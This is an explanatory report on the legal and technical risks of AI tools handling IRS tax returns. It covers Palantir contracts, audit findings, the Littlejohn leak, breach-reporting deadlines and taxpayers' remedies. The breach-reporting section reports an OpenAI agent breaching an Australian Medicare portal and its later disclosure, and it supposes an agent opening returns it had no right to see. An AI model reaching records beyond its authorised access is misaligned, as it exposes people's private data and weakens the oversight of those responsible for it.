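GSA's accounts of who receives the prompts are hard to reconcile. According to the trial policy, the model vendors have no access to prompts, answers or uploaded documents. But the June assessment lists "AI Service Providers" as recipients of prompts and answers, under contracts that ban training on government data. These providers may be cloud companies running sealed copies of the models. A tax agency would need to know exactly who receives the prompts before sending any tax returns.

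GSA's *USAi System Rules of Behavior* bans classified information but leaves other sensitive data to each agency's policy. IRS staff could therefore enter tax information only if the documentation for the IRS's use of USAi explicitly authorised it.

### Shared tools inside the Treasury

Treasury has also had a single department-wide user agreement for AI systems since October 2025, and the IRS requires its own AI uses to follow it. *After broad workforce cuts, Treasury unit looks to add new IT talent* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the Treasury Common Services Center is "breaking down technology silos" and promoting AI. Treasury's offices can share technology without sharing records. If Treasury did put tax returns in a common tool, Treasury staff outside the IRS could legally open them only if their duties involved tax administration or another exception applied.

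### Palantir's work at the IRS

Since 2018, the IRS's Criminal Investigation division has used Lead and Case Analytics, a platform from the data analytics company Palantir, to find connections between people, accounts and transactions. This is the best-documented case of the IRS joining records, and the agency says the platform doesn't use AI. The Intercept's *Palantir Is Helping Trump’s IRS Conduct “Massive-Scale” Data Mining* (2026) drew on contract records, obtained by the watchdog group American Oversight, that describe a system combining tax returns, health insurance data, bank statements and "all available" data from Treasury's financial crimes unit. The system can also map calls, texts and emails between people. The IRS had paid Palantir more than $130 million.

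The IRS describes the platform in *CI LCA Cloud* (2025), a December 2025 privacy assessment for moving it to Palantir's government cloud. A manager must approve each user's access, and the system logs what users do and which data they see. After background checks, some contractors have full access to the personal information in the interface. The IRS answered "No" when asked whether the system uses AI and "No" when asked whether it discloses personal information to third parties outside the agency. In the second answer, the IRS apparently doesn't count contractors as third parties, although section 6103 treats giving them returns as a disclosure that needs an exception.

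American Oversight's director, Chioma Chukwu, objected to consolidating so much sensitive data "into a single system with minimal transparency". Neither Palantir nor the IRS answered The Intercept's questions. Consolidation can also improve security. According to procurement documents in 404 Media's *Here is the Contract for Palantir’s Super API for the IRS*, IRS Criminal Investigation keeps case files in folders on individual agents' computers, shared office drives and locked cabinets. A central system can apply the same permissions everywhere and record each search. But if the IRS later added an AI agent, a mistake in the AI agent's permissions could expose the whole collection rather than the files on one laptop.

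Palantir also supplies a newer tool, the Selection and Analytic Platform (SNAP, unrelated to the federal food assistance program). FindLaw, citing reporting in *Wired*, describes it as an AI tool in a pilot to identify the highest-value cases for audit. HigherGov's *2023H225A00002-205AE926F00047*, a contract record from March 2026, lists the contract's maximum value as about $2.25 million and its purpose as fraud detection and compliance analytics.

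A third Palantir project could affect far more of the IRS's systems. In September 2025 the agency ordered a unified API to make its data "easily accessible to any app", under a one-year contract worth up to $14.2 million, according to HigherGov's *2023H225A00002-205AE925F00202*. Treasury said the API would support software development, automation and data analysis, and make federal employees more efficient. 404 Media explains that "any app" means any app the IRS chooses, so the phrase doesn't refer to public access or a link to other agencies.

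A common API would let the IRS check tags, users and purposes in one place instead of rebuilding those checks in every old database. It would also make a badly configured account more dangerous, because an agent with broad rights to the API could use one misdirected question to reach records that previously required several separate logins.

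## Audits, breach reports and remedies

A badly configured account could expose the landscaper's return for months before anyone noticed. Several official bodies look for such faults, but each can see only some of the systems the return passes through.

| Who checks | What they can see | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| IRS Office of Safeguards | Systems and records of agencies that receive tax data | The cloud provider's internal systems |
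| FedRAMP assessor | The provider's security controls | How one agency's staff use the service |
| TIGTA | IRS staff, systems and files, including tax returns | Vendors' systems, unless it demands their records |
| GAO | Programs across the government | Recent changes, because its audits can take years |
| Agency privacy office | The project team's description of its tool | Data or features the team left out |
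| Courts | Evidence that the parties produce | Anything nobody sues over |

TIGTA operates independently even though it belongs to the Treasury Department, as the IRS does, according to TIGTA's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025).

The vendor's own machines get the least direct government inspection. The IRS relies on the FedRAMP assessor, a private firm that the provider normally hires, and tells agencies that they don't need to review their cloud providers. This avoids duplicate inspections of the same data centre by fifty states, and an assessor that approved a bad service would risk its accreditation. But the assessor would not normally check whether the provider deleted a particular state's prompt log on the promised day.

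The contract wording that the IRS requires lets the IRS or the agency, with 24 hours' notice, send inspectors to the contractor's premises and run scanning software on machines that handle tax data. The IRS warns agencies that this wording must bind the cloud provider and not only a reseller. If a state put the wording only in its contract with an integrator, its inspectors could visit the integrator's office but might have no right to enter the data centre.

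The IRS can't inspect every government agency that receives taxpayer data. In an earlier review, GAO found cases where the IRS had no direct authority to inspect an agency's safeguards, and suggested that Congress could grant it.

### What auditors found in the IRS's AI records

Auditors often choose which AI systems to examine from the agency's own list. In its March 2026 report, GAO found that the IRS's list omitted several AI tools that officials said they had bought to help build criminal cases. Another 11 uses took a year or more to appear on the list. The IRS began work in November 2022 on a system that looks for possible insider threats among its users, but didn't list it until June 2025. Officials said some of the delays occurred because the rules on what to list kept changing and staff needed time to learn them.

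More than a quarter of the entries didn't explain how the AI would benefit the agency. Without knowing what a project is for, a privacy reviewer can't judge whether the model needs a taxpayer's medical deductions. The IRS accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations, including better quality checks on the list.

GAO worked on this audit from April 2024 to March 2026 but used the list from June 2025, so its figures would not include a tool that started reading tax returns in July 2025.

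TIGTA's *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Practices*, which Targeted News Service dates to 24 September 2026, reported the unassessed risks and missing testing documents mentioned earlier. The missing documents don't prove that nobody tested the models. Bracken reports that IRS staff had been checking the quality of the data, but that managers hadn't made it a priority to document or standardise the checks. TIGTA's sample of five high-impact uses is also too small to estimate how common these gaps are across the agency. Still, if the landscaper disputed the audit memo, the IRS would need those documents to show that it had tested the tool properly.

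The IRS agreed with TIGTA and said it would finish, by November 2026, impact assessments for the high-impact AI it already uses. The White House had generally required agencies to have such safeguards in place by April.

The security of the agency's ordinary systems is a more immediate concern. O'Bannon (2026) reports in *IRS Cybersecurity Program Was Not Effective for Fiscal Year 2026, Says Report* that six of seven sampled systems had critical flaws that the IRS had not fixed within the required 30 days. If an agency keeps its own prompt log to avoid relying on a vendor, a thief could exploit an unfixed flaw in the system that stores the log to reach it.

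### IRS staff who looked up celebrities

TIGTA also examined whether IRS employees look at tax records they have no reason to see. It took a limited list of government officials, business leaders and entertainers and searched for suspicious visits to their accounts between 2022 and 2025. Speck's *Three Intersections of Taxpayer Privacy and the IRS* (2026) reports that TIGTA found 52 employees had opened the accounts of 30 of these people. TIGTA concluded that the IRS "lacks sufficient preventative controls to stop unauthorized access".

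Employees got around the controls by searching for a taxpayer by name. An AI tool with access to tax records could easily have the same weakness, because employees would naturally type requests like "show me last year's return for this person". The tool would need to check that the employee was working on that person's case.

The true number of improper searches is probably higher than TIGTA could find with its list. Famous people suit this kind of test because few employees have a work reason to open their files. An employee who looks up a neighbour or a former spouse is harder to spot. If monitoring software wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the 10 million prompts in the earlier example, staff would have to check 10,000 false alarms a year.

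Political Wire's *IRS Employees Looked at Celebrities' Tax Records* (2026), quoting the *Wall Street Journal*, notes that looking at a return without authority is illegal even if the employee tells nobody outside the government. But prosecutions are rare. FedScoop reported that TIGTA investigated 1,028 apparent cases of unauthorised access in fiscal years 2018 to 2023. According to The Washington Times (2024), prosecutors declined all but six, for reasons that included the employee's motive, the size of the breach and whether the employee had passed the information on. The IRS can still discipline or dismiss employees who are not prosecuted.

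Several IRS offices supervise the agency's contractors, but GAO found that none had an overall view of contractors' unauthorised access. As of December 2022, the IRS had also left seven tax processing systems off the inventory it uses to monitor such access.

### The Littlejohn leak

Charles Littlejohn worked on IRS contracts for the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton. In 2018 he searched an IRS database for Donald Trump's tax returns, using broad search terms to hide whom he was looking for. He evaded the IRS's checks for large data transfers by uploading the records to a private website, and he gave them to the *New York Times*. In 2020 he took records of thousands of the wealthiest Americans and gave them to ProPublica, which began publishing articles based on them in June 2021.

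Littlejohn pleaded guilty in October 2023 to one count of unauthorised disclosure. In January 2024 a judge sentenced him to five years in prison, the maximum for that count. The IRS was still sending notices to some affected taxpayers in late 2024, more than three years after ProPublica's first article. In 2026 the Treasury Department put the number of affected taxpayers at about 406,000.

In January 2026 Treasury cancelled all 31 of its contracts with Booz Allen, which it said were worth $4.8 million a year and $21 million in total. Treasury Secretary Bessent said the company had failed to protect sensitive data. Booz Allen replied that the crime took place on government systems, which it could not monitor. The contracts were a tiny part of the company's annual revenue of roughly $12 billion, but the damage to its reputation may have cost it more.

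A hosted model would reverse that division of responsibility. If a cloud provider's technician copied the landscaper's return from a server, the provider's logs might record it but the IRS's would not. The IRS would then depend on the provider to notice the theft and report it.

### How quickly a vendor must report a breach

Under the IRS's cloud guidance, an agency that receives tax data and its cloud provider must report an unauthorised disclosure or data breach to the Office of Safeguards within 24 hours. GSA's proposed AI clause allowed 72 hours. If both applied to the same incident, the vendor would have to meet the 24-hour deadline for the tax data. A report after one day will often be incomplete, because the vendor may not yet know whose records the intruder saw. But it lets the agency close the account before more records leak, and the vendor can send the details later.

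A reporting deadline doesn't help if nobody discovers the breach, or if the organisation that discovers it has no duty to report it. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, and that the Australian government was not told until September, at least two months later. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The table compares the duties that might apply to such an incident.

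| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Would it apply to the Medicare portal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRS cloud guidance | The agency and its cloud provider | 24 hours | No, it protects only US federal tax data |
| GSA's proposed AI clause | The contractor | 72 hours | No, it covers only US government contracts |
| EU's GDPR | The organisation responsible for the data | 72 hours after learning of the breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Not to an Australian agency's handling of Australian patients' records |
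| Australia's Privacy Act | The organisation that holds the data | Up to 30 days to assess a suspected breach, then as soon as practicable | Yes, for the agency, if personal data was involved and serious harm was likely |

The Australian duty to report would have fallen mainly on the agency responsible for the portal, which could act only once it knew or suspected that something had happened. OpenAI might have had a separate duty if its own systems had kept patients' records and someone had then accessed them without authorisation.

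If OpenAI had instead supplied the state's audit tool, and its agent had opened returns that the examiner had no right to see, the 24-hour rule would have applied, and a September report of a breach discovered in June would have broken it. But if an agent working for an unrelated customer had broken into the state's system, OpenAI's contract with that customer would not normally have required it to tell the state. A contract clause on breaches protects a government only from the companies it has hired and their subcontractors. To close this gap, a law would have to require AI developers to notify anyone their agents harm, whether or not the victim is a customer.

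### Penalties and lawsuits

US law provides two criminal penalties for misusing tax records and several civil remedies.

| Remedy | Who can face it | What must be shown | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 7213 of the tax code | Federal employees, contractors and their staff | Wilful disclosure | Up to five years in prison |
| Section 7213A | The same people | Wilful inspection without authority | Up to one year in prison |
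| Section 7431 | The United States for its employees' acts; otherwise the person or company responsible | Knowing or negligent inspection or disclosure | $1,000 for each act, or the actual loss if greater; sometimes punitive damages |
| Privacy Act | A federal agency | An intentional or wilful violation that caused financial loss | The loss, with a minimum of $1,000 |
| Injunction | Usually an agency | Continuing or imminent harm | A court order to stop |

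Section 7431 is the most useful of these for the landscaper because it covers negligence and doesn't require proof of a financial loss. Damages for one unlawful disclosure for each of the 406,000 taxpayers in the Littlejohn case would total $406 million, which would matter even to a large vendor.

The Privacy Act offers a much weaker remedy. The Supreme Court held in *FAA v. Cooper* (2012) that its damages cover only proven financial loss, so distress at seeing one's debts made public isn't enough. A federal appeals court in Washington has held that people can't use the Privacy Act to sue over tax disclosures, because Congress wrote a specific remedy for those in the tax code.

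An injunction can stop a practice that affects many people, as the immigration data cases showed, but it can't undo the disclosure once a stranger has read someone's tax return.

### Who would be liable for a leak through the audit tool

The right defendant for the landscaper to sue would depend on who made the mistake.

| What went wrong | Likely defendant under section 7431 | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
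| An IRS examiner pasted the return into a public chatbot | The United States | Showing that a disclosure took place if no person read the return |
| A cloud technician opened the prompt log out of curiosity | The technician, and possibly the employer | Finding out that it happened |
| The integrator sent prompts to an unapproved supplier | The integrator | Tracing the return through several companies |
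| A hacker stole the log from a poorly secured server | The provider, if a court counts the theft as its disclosure | Section 7431 covers disclosure and inspection, not bad security in itself |

Section 7431 also has a defence for disclosures based on a good-faith but mistaken reading of the law. The government would struggle to use it in the chatbot case, because IRS policy forbids the examiner's conduct.

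The line between a contractor and a federal employee can also be disputed. When the hedge fund founder Ken Griffin sued over the Littlejohn leak, the government argued that the United States was not liable because Littlejohn worked for a contractor. A judge allowed the section 7431 claim to continue in 2024, and the IRS settled that June with a public apology. The settlement left the question unresolved. If a later court accepted the government's argument, a taxpayer might have to sue an individual technician who could not pay the damages.

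Remedies are even harder to get after a hack. After thieves used stolen personal details to obtain tax transcripts from an IRS website in 2015, some of the victims sued. In *Welborn v. IRS* (2016), a federal judge dismissed their case, ruling that a complaint about weak safeguards did not amount to a claim that the IRS had disclosed their returns. A vendor whose prompt log was stolen could likewise argue that it had not disclosed the data. The agency might do better with a contract claim, so its contract should require the vendor to pay for notices and other costs after any breach, however the intruder got in.

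The landscaper might never learn enough to sue anyone. The IRS must notify a taxpayer when prosecutors charge someone with unlawfully viewing or disclosing the taxpayer's records, or when a government agency proposes to discipline an employee for it. That rule wouldn't require notice if a cloud provider quietly dismissed a technician and nobody brought charges. State data breach laws might, particularly if a Social Security number leaked, but their terms vary. The tax code requires the IRS to keep a record of many disclosures but exempts disclosures to contractors, so the landscaper couldn't count on that record to show which AI vendors had received the return.

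People who do sue often have unusual access to information. Speck describes an IRS special agent who sued the agency in October 2026, alleging that officials had given his tax information to prosecutors in retaliation for whistleblowing. An insider may learn who received a file and why. The landscaper would probably have to find out from a breach notice, a journalist or a suspicious coincidence, such as a competitor who knew about the sister's loan.

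The two-year limit for suing under section 7431 would run from the date the landscaper discovered the leak, so a vendor couldn't escape a suit by hiding the breach for two years. But a federal court would also require a real injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court rejected damages claims from 6,332 people whose credit files wrongly linked them to a list of terrorists and criminals, because TransUnion had not sent those files to anyone outside the company.

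A vendor could compare an exposed prompt log that no outsider opened to those unsent files. The landscaper would have a better case if a technician had read the return, because courts have long treated prying into private affairs as an injury. Only access logs could show whether anyone had read the exposed return, so the agency and the vendor should keep them long enough to investigate a breach discovered late.
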